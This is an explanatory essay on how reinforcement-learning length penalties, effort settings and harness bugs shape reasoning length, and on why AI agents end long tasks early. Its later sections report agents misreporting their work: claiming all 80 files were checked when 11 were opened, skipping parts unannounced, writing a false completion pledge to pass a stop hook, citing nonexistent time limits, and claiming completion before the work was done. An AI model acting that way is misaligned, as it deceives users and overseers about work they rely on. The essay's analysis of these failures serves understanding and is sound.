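Guo and colleagues also found that PPO is sensitive to λ. On a set of maths problems, it did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95 and nearly as well with λ = 1.0. They point out that PPO has another pressure towards brevity because it usually subtracts a KL penalty at every token, so longer outputs can accumulate a larger penalty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), which trained with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, makes the same point.

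### Why success might shorten outputs and failure lengthen them

Fatemi and colleagues argue that PPO has a built-in tendency to shorten right answers and lengthen wrong ones. With λ below 1, the final reward affects mainly the last 1/(1 − λ) tokens, or about 20 when λ is 0.95. Averaged over an output of *T* tokens, the loss is then roughly

−*R*/(*T*(1 − λ)),

where *R* is the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. If *R* is 1, the loss is −0.1 for 200 tokens and −0.02 for 1,000. If *R* is −1, it is 0.1 and 0.02. Lower is better, so short successes beat long ones and long failures beat short ones.

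The *T* in this formula comes from averaging over the output's tokens. Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in PPO programs but not in PPO's formula, so the two groups describe much the same bias, even though Fatemi and colleagues reject Liu's account of it.

They also give an argument about GRPO that doesn't depend on the division. Training on a wrong rollout lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the end-of-text token, which makes the model less likely to stop there. Their proof holds the earlier tokens fixed, but in practice the update lowers the probability of those tokens too, which makes stopping at those earlier points more likely. In the crude model with a constant *h*, punishing a wrong rollout lengthens outputs only if that rollout was shorter than average.

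Their experiments show that the effect of failure on length depends on the training method. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. The loss fell as the outputs grew, as their formula predicts. When they used GRPO on four unsolvable problems, the advantages were all zero, which left only the KL term, and outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

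They then trained two versions of R1 with PPO on eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. Average length fell by 54% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 40% for one with 7 billion. These are the smaller model's results:

| Test | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 |
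| AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and engineering) | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 |

Fatemi and colleagues conclude that shorter outputs did not reduce accuracy, but both models lost between one and three points on every maths test. The average rose slightly only because of the multiple-choice science questions. On AIME, with 30 problems and four attempts at each, a loss that small could be due to chance. They also selected the saved versions of the models partly for short outputs. Most of the removed tokens evidently contributed little to accuracy, but some may have helped with the harder problems.

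Right answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 529 tokens on the MATH-500 problems it got right and 1,107 on those it got wrong. This is weak evidence that brevity helps, because models write longer answers to hard problems and also get them wrong more often.

### What lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Its outputs grew steadily longer during training, while its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to solve problems by thinking for longer. Liu and colleagues think the update rule may have produced part of the growth in length, and Fatemi and colleagues think it produced most of it.

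There is good evidence that longer reasoning earned more reward. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and score jumped. Length would have risen anyway, since rollouts that used to hit the limit could now continue, but the higher score suggests that some of them used the extra tokens to reach the right answer. Outputs also grew along with reward under Dr. GRPO and DAPO's token averaging, so the growth doesn't depend on dividing the loss by each rollout's length.

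Two papers also give evidence that the division lengthens wrong answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote much longer wrong answers than right ones during training with GRPO. In a small comparison on 100 school maths questions in *R²PO* (2026), right answers still averaged 212 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while wrong ones had grown from 281 to 295. The increase is in the predicted direction, but it is only 5% and is based on the few questions that the model got wrong.

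R1-Zero's training may not have divided by response length. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each rollout as a whole and has no factor of 1/|*o*ᵢ|, unlike the GRPO formula that other researchers attribute to DeepSeek's 2024 paper. The bias that Liu and colleagues identified can't explain R1-Zero's growth in response length if the printed formula is exact, but it may have contributed if the formula is shorthand.

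Longer outputs with more self-checking don't necessarily show that a model has learned a new skill. Liu and colleagues found that the pretrained model behind R1-Zero wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its answers containing them weren't necessarily more accurate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1's performance on each problem declines beyond a certain output length.

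The most plausible account is that useful reasoning drove most of the early growth in length, and that in systems that divide by length, this rule then added tokens mainly to wrong answers. Dividing by length rewards longer wrong answers whether or not the extra text brings the model closer to a solution. The extra text can still look like persistence, since the model keeps going when it hasn't found the answer.

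The limit on rollout length, by contrast, favors shorter responses. Developers usually penalize a rollout that reaches the limit without giving an answer, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. When Yu and colleagues left such rollouts out of the update instead, their model's AIME score rose from 30 to 36.

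## Length penalties, effort settings and what they cost

A cap on rollout length is already a crude length penalty, and many developers also add a term to the reward that lowers the score of longer outputs. They do this mainly to save money. Arora and Zanette (2025) point out in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* that a company may have to run its reasoning model at a loss to match a competitor's. As an example of waste, they cite a small version of R1 that wrote more than a page of reasoning before it answered "How much is 1+1?"

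Long reasoning also makes people wait. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes users whose screens seemed to freeze because Claude Opus 4.6 was thinking for so long. Anthropic also calls its next model, Opus 4.7, "quite verbose" and lists model training among the tools it used to counter this. That is the most direct support so far for Bengio's remark that companies train models to economise, but it doesn't settle much, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the training shortened the model's reasoning or only the prose that users see.

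Published penalties differ mainly in which rollouts lose reward:

- A penalty on every rollout subtracts a cost for length whether or not the answer is right.
- A penalty on correct rollouts only makes a short right answer worth more than a long one, and gives every wrong answer the same score.
- Truncation gives no reward to a rollout that exceeds a fixed limit. Length below the limit doesn't matter.
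- A budget penalty lowers the reward of a rollout that misses a target length.

A budget penalty can take its target length from the prompt. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes LCPO, which trains a model to obey instructions such as "Think for 2,000 tokens". *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* instead builds the target into the reward, which changes in a single step at that length. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses the discount γ, which most developers leave at 1, as a small penalty on each token.

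### When extra work pays

Arora and Zanette penalise correct rollouts only. At the strongest setting they tried, the reward is

R = accuracy × (1 − 0.4·σ(*z*)).

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Length is measured by *z*, the number of standard deviations by which the rollout is longer than the average correct rollout for the same question. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to 0 for very short rollouts, 0.5 at the average length and close to 1 for very long rollouts.

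A correct rollout of average length receives a reward of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80. A correct rollout one standard deviation longer receives 0.71, because σ(1) is about 0.73. The extra work therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 13% in relative terms. If attempts of average length succeed half the time, the longer ones have to succeed about 57% of the time.

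This bar is low on a hard question, where raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 11.3% is enough, but it can be impossible to clear on an easy one. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a final check would make it right every time but add one standard deviation to the length. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 without the check and 0.71 with it, so training discourages the check.

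The incentive to shorten outputs does not weaken as they get shorter. Because *z* measures length relative to the other rollouts, the average correct rollout earns about 0.80 whether it has 10,000 tokens or 500, and a rollout that is shorter than the others still earns more. Outputs stop getting shorter when further shortening lowers accuracy too much, or when the KL term keeps the model from changing further.

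However, this reward never makes giving up the best policy. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length and a right one earns at least 0.6, so the model loses nothing by trying for longer on a question it usually fails. This holds only while the weight on length is well below 1. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that too large a weight can push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero, where it earns no more than a wrong one.

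### Charging for failures

Penalizing the length of every rollout, whether or not it succeeds, can make giving up the best policy on a hard problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.01. An attempt that takes 10,000 tokens and succeeds 5% of the time has an expected reward of 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, while giving up at once earns roughly 0. Under Arora and Zanette's reward, the same attempt has an expected reward of at least 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so trying is better than giving up.

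In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with both kinds of penalty. Their penalty on every rollout was 0.3 × length/8,192, where 8,192 tokens was the maximum reasoning length. Using the full length was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by about 30 percentage points over an instant guess. The table compares the models after 1,200 training steps (1,000 for the one without a penalty).

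| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 | 30.0% | 13,298 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 | 33.3% | 11,836 |
| Penalty on correct rollouts only | 84.4% | 2,255 | 10.0% | 8,191 |
| Penalty on every rollout | 68.0% | 561 | 0.0% | 1,810 |
| Adaptive penalty on correct rollouts | 88.4% | 2,134 | 36.7% | 8,922 |

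Applying the penalty to every rollout eventually produced a model that put almost no effort into its answers, and its accuracy on AIME fell to zero. After 400 steps, the same model still scored 86.8% on MATH-500 with 3,279 tokens, so a developer who stopped there would have thought the penalty had worked.

Applying the length penalty only to correct rollouts was safer, but one of the two runs still collapsed halfway through training and ended at 59.6% on MATH-500 with 591 tokens. The table shows the better run. Lee and colleagues' adaptive method avoided such a collapse by strengthening the penalty while accuracy held and relaxing it when accuracy fell. However, its accuracy on problems in the hardest fifth of MATH-500's difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Accuracy on the easiest problems didn't change, although the model used 79% fewer tokens on them. The apparent gain on AIME amounts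 to two problems, and all the runs used one small model.

Part of the trouble comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 rollouts for a question are wrong, eight with 1,000 tokens and eight with 2,000. Without a length penalty, the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty on every rollout, the rewards differ slightly, and the division scales up that difference so that the short failures get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Right and wrong answers get these same advantages when half of a group succeeds. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because the division cancels out its size.

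Lee and colleagues go further and say that these advantages can grow without limit as the lengths converge. But their formula for a group of two gives exactly 1 however close the two lengths are. The weaker claim is enough to explain how a tiny penalty could do great harm.

Arora and Zanette had already found the same problem in groups where every answer is right. If the penalty spreads the rewards evenly between 1 − α and 1, where α is the weight on length (0.4 in the example), the shortest answer's advantage is √3, or about 1.73, for any α. When they divided by the standard deviation in training, length and accuracy both dropped sharply, so they left that step out. The same problem may explain why Lee and colleagues' second run failed.

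Penalizing the length of wrong answers doesn't always lead to collapse. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a length penalty that applied whether or not the answer was right. The penalty subtracted from the reward was half the ratio of the output's length to the maximum length. On a yes-or-no task about flaws in stories, the model became more accurate and more efficient. According to the paper, the same penalty will probably be harder to balance for long pieces of writing, where shortening removes part of what the user wanted.

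### What the penalties did to accuracy

Arora and Zanette found small losses in accuracy at low values of α. They trained two small versions of R1 for 100 steps on about 3,200 maths problems, without the harmful division. With α at 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter version's outputs on MATH-500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and it lost 1% in accuracy. With α at 0.2, its outputs on AIME fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and it lost 2%. At 0.4, outputs shortened faster, but accuracy fell further.

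The penalty shortened responses most on problems that needed the least reasoning. Compared with the same training without a penalty, an α of 0.2 cut token use by 77% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and by 22% on AIME. Training on correctness alone also made these models briefer, so the penalty caused only part of the total shortening.

They also prove that the penalty does not reduce accuracy at the optimum. The proof assumes that the model can learn any distribution of answers and that every question has a right answer. Under these assumptions, the best model is always right, so only the length of its answers can improve. The proof doesn't cover the disputed case, in which a model gets more questions right when it reasons for longer.

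Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that developers have blamed the length penalty for a fault of the training method. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 with plain truncation at 4,000 tokens. At first, all 16 rollouts failed for about half of the questions, mostly because they ran past the limit. The model therefore trained mainly on questions it could already answer briefly.

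Later the imbalance reversed, and questions that every rollout answered correctly grew to nearly 40% of each batch. Outputs settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Clipping was a third problem. It affected only about 1% of tokens, but these were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to start a new line of reasoning.

Liu, Dong and colleagues discarded the questions on which every rollout got the same reward, loosened the clipping, and scaled rewards over the whole batch rather than question by question. With these changes, outputs shrank and then grew again until they filled the allowed length. The final model's outputs were more than 70% shorter than the original's, with no loss of accuracy. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also found that a cap of about 4,000 tokens shortened answers while mostly preserving accuracy, and that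 adding a length penalty shortened them further.

Truncation needn't make a model worse at maths, but the result also depends on the training problems. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained on a smaller set of problems, accuracy fell on some tasks, and they had to blend the new model with the old one to recover it. The blended model used 47% fewer tokens.

The point in training at which a length penalty is introduced also matters. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used a penalty that deducts 0.5 from the reward for the longest rollout for a question, right or wrong, and adds 0.5 for the shortest if it is correct. Other rollouts fall in between according to their length, but a wrong one never gets a bonus. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied this penalty from the start of training on logic puzzles. Outputs quickly became very short,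 the model tried fewer kinds of solution, and accuracy was unstable or fell. Kimi's developers had noticed that early use could do harm, so they applied the penalty only after the main training.

Yuan, Xie and colleagues instead penalize length only while accuracy is close to its best level so far. The penalty applies only to correct rollouts that exceed the shortest correct one by some margin (200 tokens for the puzzles). They started from Qwen2.5-7B and measured length both as an average over training and at the end.

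| Penalty | Accuracy on puzzles | Average tokens during training | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Kimi's, after the main training | 82% | 1,477 | 763 |
| Arora and Zanette's, throughout | 68% | 772 | 843 |
| Delayed penalty | 93% | 889 | 535 |

The model with the delayed penalty solved more puzzles than the model with no penalty and wrote about a fifth as much. Most of the unpenalised model's text evidently added length rather than effort. The benefit was smaller on a set of maths tests, where the model with the delayed penalty scored 48.0% using 1,700 tokens and the unpenalised model scored 47.2% using 3,072.

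Arora and Zanette's penalty did much worse here than in their own trials, scoring only 35.5% on the same maths tests. A rival's version of a method is weak evidence against it, but these results suggest that the same formula can be nearly harmless in one training program and harmful in another.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares length penalties of many strengths under otherwise matched conditions. Accuracy was usually highest at an intermediate output length. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised version scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Stronger penalties pushed outputs below the best length, and accuracy fell. For Qwen3-1.7B, though, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised version.

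The penalty behind the 24.7% figure is a compromise between the two kinds discussed above. It applies to every rollout, but is multiplied by the share of rollouts in the group that answered the question correctly. That share never falls below one rollout in the group. In a group of 16, the multiplier is 1 if every rollout is correct and 1/16 if one or none is, so the model has little incentive to give up on hard questions.

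The paper also looked at the answer each model gave most often over many attempts at a problem. This answer was right more often when outputs were longer, even where single attempts became less accurate. Longer reasoning therefore still helped models find the right answer, but individual attempts strayed from it more often. A moderate length penalty helps a developer who wants one answer per question, but it may hurt one who can sample many answers and use the most common.

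### Shortcuts on other tasks

In nearly all of these trials, researchers train a model on problems with checkable answers and then test it on similar problems. In early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects on other kinds of tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 2,400 maths problems with the reward from the worked example above. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, although they tested each saved version of the model only once on each problem.

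In one test, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". The original model recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with the length penalty, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph and reported no mistakes. With 100 attempts per model, the ten-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be.

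The model chose the quicker method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed how it approached the task, rather than just making it more likely to stop at any given point. This happened even though the training problems had contained no spelling tasks. When the researchers told the model to work step by step, it went back to checking every word, so it could still do this but did it less often without being told to.

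In a second test, on programming, the model had to take one method (a named block of code) out of a class (the larger unit containing it), turn it into a separate function, update whatever referred to it and return the complete code. The researchers used their most compressed version, trained for another 60 steps with a weight of 0.6. Its success rate fell sharply on two of the tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the method used to be, leaving out everything after that point.

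None of the omitted code needed changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need one, the model's performance recovered completely. They conclude that the model still did the essential part of the task and skipped only the copying. That reading is generous, because the instructions asked for complete, working code, and a user who saved the output over the old file would lose every method the model had left out. By ordinary standards, the model stopped prematurely when it could have gone further. Nobody could have caught the omission by reading the model's reasoning, which didn't mention it.

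The result for faithfulness was the opposite. Reasoning is faithful if it reveals what actually led the model to its answer, and a model under pressure to be brief might leave that out. The researchers asked 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. Among the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, they counted how often the model stated in its reasoning that the answer depended on the hint.

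The more the penalty had shortened a model's reasoning on maths, the more often the model reported relying on the hint. This held for Qwen3-4B and two other small models. Shorter reasoning tends to be more faithful anyway, but that explained only about 41% of the increase in the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B. The penalised model was also more likely to report using the hint when asked afterwards.

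Arora and Zanette reported that their penalty made models less faithful. They searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so a model counted as faithful if it mentioned the hint, even if it then claimed it would ignore the hint. The two later researchers mostly reproduced this result with the same measure, so the disagreement comes from how faithfulness is defined. The later definition is better, but the researchers who used it couldn't explain the penalty's effect.

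Overall, they found more shortcuts and more curt refusals of requests involving fraud, but nothing they considered seriously harmful. In 100 real user conversations, an AI judge detected no clear change in invented facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information. However, the models were small, and the researchers couldn't shorten outputs below about 15% of their original length without damaging the models' abilities.

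### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

A deployed model can also do less work because of how its maker configured it. Claude Code has an effort setting that adjusts how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. Higher effort generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance faster. Anthropic chooses the default, and most users keep it.

In April 2026 (on 2 April, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*), Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. Nolan reports that Laurenzo concluded the tool no longer thought deeply and had become "lazy". Laurenzo's team used a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn, to catch it giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. According to TechRadar,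 such cases rose from none in early March to around 10 a day. Claw Times, relaying a report in The Register, adds that the agent's average number of code reads before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. That drop is better evidence of lost effort than any token count, because an agent that has read the surrounding code is less likely to break it.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, disputed part of the audit. He pointed out that once Anthropic hid the reasoning from users, the logs on their computers no longer contained it, so an analysis of those logs could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But the audit found that the depth of reasoning had already fallen by about 67% by late February, before Anthropic began to hide it. Hidden reasoning also can't explain why the agent read less code. Cherny acknowledged two changes that could have reduced reasoning.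 Adaptive thinking, which lets the model vary how long it thinks, began on 9 February, and the default effort was lowered in March, so only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the fall in February. Claude itself may have done the audit's analysis. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is a version with the same figures and a note that Claude produced it.

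Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions. Later in April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes of its own:

- On 4 March it lowered the default effort from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks and much less delay. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it went on clearing it at every turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things and repeat itself until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
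- On 16 April it added an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests then showed a drop of 3% on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Nolan's summary mentions the attempt at concision as a cause of the laziness in the audit, but the word limits came two weeks after the audit, so they can't explain anything Laurenzo measured. The lower effort setting and the bug can explain some of those results.

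None of the three changes involved retraining a model, and developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API saw no decline. Users therefore saw an agent become "lazy" and recover within weeks without any change to the underlying model. A complaint about laziness is poor evidence about training unless one also knows the effort setting, the instructions and how the harness handles the model's reasoning. The bug also shows that length and effort can differ, because Claude still wrote the reasoning, and users still paid for it, but later turns could no longer use it.

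Training affects how a model responds to such settings and how much it reasons when adaptive thinking leaves that decision to the model. In another post, bcherny examined five transcripts from a user whose requests had all been sent at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, but was correct on the turns where it had reasoned at length. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested replacing it with a fixed budget while his team investigated the model.

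## Why agents stop before a long task is finished

Lower effort settings and a bug explain part of what Claude Code's users saw in the spring of 2026, but agents also stop early in other circumstances. Nolan reports a case described by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A user gave Claude Code 80 files and asked it to check each one, flag problems and fix what it could. Claude opened only 11 of the files, but said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report as proof.

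Russell was passing on someone else's story, and without a log of the session nobody can say why Claude stopped. In the story, Claude stopped after 11 files and then vouched for 69 others that it hadn't read. These are separate faults and may have different causes.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a more detailed account in his 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He runs agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, unsupervised for long periods on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it.

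In another case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code that a user could interrupt while it was running. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't, so at least in this case the model could recognise that its work was unfinished.

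Greenblatt also tried to prevent the behaviour. Instructions to be thorough often had no effect. He then added a stop hook that let the agent finish only after it wrote a set sentence promising that the work was complete and that it had gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence even when it was false. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing parts, the agent cited time constraints that didn't exist.

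These are one user's impressions and include no counts. Greenblatt says his tasks are harder to check than most people's. He expects the problem to fade, and puts the chance that it will be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing, with each new model. According to one reader's summary of the Opus 4.8 card, people who used the model before release complained informally that it paused early, and some said it told them to go to bed. The card also gives examples of the model falling short of a human researcher. In one, it claimed to be monitoring proposed code changes when it wasn't.

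Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 has no section on early stopping. It reports "a substantial improvement in disclosing bad or lazy behavior", but that concerns whether the model admits to such behaviour. An agent that opened 11 of 80 files would do well on this measure if it said so.

In another test on the card, "Lazy investigation", Claude has to find out why a computing job is failing. The evidence is confusing enough that a careless agent might take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to reach the right conclusion on every problem. However, the right decision is always to leave the machine alone, so a model that is merely reluctant to act also does well. Anthropic says this is why Opus 4.7 outscored the more capable Mythos 5. A perfect score is therefore little evidence that a model will finish a long task.

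### How often agents stop too soon

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often agents stop early. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) tested agents on 108 office and technical tasks across 32 applications, such as running students' homework programs and entering the grades. The best model at the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, completed 38.6% of them.

The researchers sorted the tasks into three groups by the average number of turns that models took. The group with the most turns wasn't clearly harder than the middle one, and two leading models did better on it. The researchers concluded that the difficulty came partly from something other than length, "possibly" from models ending tasks before they had explored enough. The early-stopping explanation is a guess, since they didn't measure it. Sorting by turns also makes the comparison less reliable, because a task that most models abandon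 early will have a low average and count as easy.

Their claim that Google's Gemini 2.5 models may give up prematurely has mixed support. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits the claim, since it took only 8.3 turns on average and completed 3.7% of tasks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 10.5% despite averaging 26.5 turns, more than Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 20.2.

Two later benchmarks record how each run ended. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 90 minutes for tasks such as reproducing a paper's experiment or repairing a broken data pipeline. The grader awards partial credit between 0 and 1, and a run passes at 0.95. The same group extended the benchmark in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026).

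| | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46 | 77 |
| Models | 17 | 15 |
| Time limit | 90 minutes | 3 hours |
| Best model | Grok 4.5, 28.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 48.1% |
| Runs that passed | 6.4% | 16.8% |
| If the agent wrongly claims to be finished | The run ends | The agent has to continue |

In version 1, Li and colleagues sorted 660 of the 732 failed runs by how they ended. In 79%, time ran out while the agent was still working. The agent stopped by itself in only 19%, and the harness failed in the rest. The runs that timed out were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. On these tasks, slow progress is a bigger problem than stopping early. But the time limit also hides some early stopping, because nobody knows how many of these agents would have quit in the second or third hour.

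Fourteen of the runs that agents ended themselves had scored at least 0.75. Li and colleagues call these false finishes and blame weak self-checking. Half came from a single legal task, on which seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Because their scores were so similar, the most likely explanation is a mistake that the task makes easy to miss. On many tasks, the agent can see only a few simple checks, and most of the score depends on hidden ones. A persistent agent would still have used the 20 minutes to look for errors. Kimi K2.6's exits look more like giving up, because it had scored only 0.11 on average when it stopped.

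Version 2.0 shows false finishes more clearly because the harness checks each claim of completion and sends the agent back to work if the claim is wrong. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra first claimed to be finished after a median of 7 minutes, although its successful runs took a median of 24. GPT-5.6 Sol first claimed to be finished after 8 minutes. All the models ran with a very high effort setting, so low effort settings can't explain these early claims.

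Across all the models, 92% of completion claims came in runs that never passed. That figure makes agents look worse than they are, because a single failing run can include many claims. If half of all runs passed on their first claim and the other half failed after 20 claims each, 95% of claims would come from failing runs, even though half of the first claims were correct. After the harness rejects a claim, the agent may also use later claims to check whether its latest change worked.

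The extra time often helped. Of the successes in version 2.0, 42% came after the first hour and 21% after the second, and even runs that never passed tended to keep gaining partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 of 46 tasks in version 1 and 14 of 47 in version 2.0 (the original 46 plus one added task). The longer limit and the forced continuation may both have helped, but Li and colleagues also repaired faults in the tasks and the harness.

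### A small chance of stopping at every step

An agent can stop early very often without any tendency to prefer stopping. Suppose it reaches 100 points at which it could end the task, and at each one it has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that it has finished. Its chance of reaching the end is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or 13%. To reach the end 90% of the time, it would have to make this mistake only about once in a thousand decisions. On a task with 1,000 decisions, even that error rate would let it finish only 37% of the time.

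The opposite mistake, continuing after the task is finished, has hardly any effect. If the agent has a 2% chance of making it, it does some unnecessary work and then gets another chance to stop, which adds about 0.02 steps on average. Although the two error rates are equal, an observer would see many abandoned tasks and almost no needless work. Greenblatt calls this a selection effect, since one decision to stop overrides any number of decisions to continue.

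The results from version 2.0 suggest that real error rates are high enough for this to matter. GPT-6 Astra's runs averaged 214 model calls per task, with 24 claims of success in each unsolved run. Even if the unsolved runs accounted for all the calls, they contained at least one claim for every 17 calls, or about 6%. These claims aren't independent errors, since an agent may make one small change and claim success again after the harness sends it back. But an ordinary harness would have ended the run at the first claim.

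Greenblatt doubts that the selection effect is the main cause. He told agents very explicitly to be thorough, and many still stopped early. He would also expect some agents to be unreasonably thorough if their judgement were merely erratic, but he never saw one that was.

The second reason is weak if errors are independent, because the calculation predicts that excess work will be rare and brief. It is stronger if an agent misjudges a whole task, since some agents should then work far too long. Greenblatt has better evidence against the selection effect. He gave agents exact conditions for stopping, and some stopped even after checking the conditions and finding that they hadn't met them, so they didn't mistakenly think they were done. Independent errors also don't explain why agents skip the harder parts of a task or why Opus 4.5 tended to stop just before its context window was full. The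 selection effect probably makes early stopping much more common than the underlying errors would suggest, but something else must produce part of the pattern.

### Penalties on length or time

Greenblatt first suggests that developers penalise long runs in training. The penalty may be reasonable for the training tasks but wrong for longer ones, where each further hour brings a gain that is small or hard to measure. The penalty applies to every token, whether or not the grader can detect the improvement.

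Such a penalty is usually meant to save money, which matters more on long runs. In version 2.0, Li and colleagues estimate that a success in the third hour cost about eight times as much as one in the first ($708 against $90), because the harness resends the run's growing history at every step. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the gap. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per failed task and $101 per solved task.

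A length penalty can cause premature stopping on tasks unlike those in training, as it did in the small model that left code half copied. This also fits Greenblatt's experience that agents stopped more often when a measured score hadn't improved for a while, which is when a penalty makes continuing least worthwhile. In the Redwood Research essay, he adds that agents used any mention of a budget or speed as a reason to finish, so he had to set budgets higher than he wanted.

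But a length penalty doesn't explain why an agent would stop near the end of its context window. If the penalty per token is fixed, the number of tokens already used makes no difference, and the agent should continue whenever further tokens are likely to earn more reward than they lose to the penalty. Under Arora and Zanette's reward, the pressure to stop even weakens for unusually long rollouts, because the penalty levels off. Anthropic hasn't said whether it penalised the length of these models' trajectories, so the only support for this explanation is the effect of length penalties in small models and a plausible motive for using them.

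### Running out of context

Many harnesses now handle a full context window by compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary so that the agent can continue. If some of the harnesses used in training ended the run instead, an agent could learn to finish before the window filled.

Training under a context limit favours early stopping only if the grader sometimes rewards incomplete work. For example, an agent might have 10,000 tokens left and a 20% chance of completing the task within them. If accepted work earns a reward of 1 and a run that overflows earns 0, continuing has an expected reward of 0.2. If the grader would accept the unfinished work 30% of the time, stopping has an expected reward of 0.3, so training favours stopping. If the grader never accepted unfinished work, stopping would earn nothing and the agent would do better to continue.

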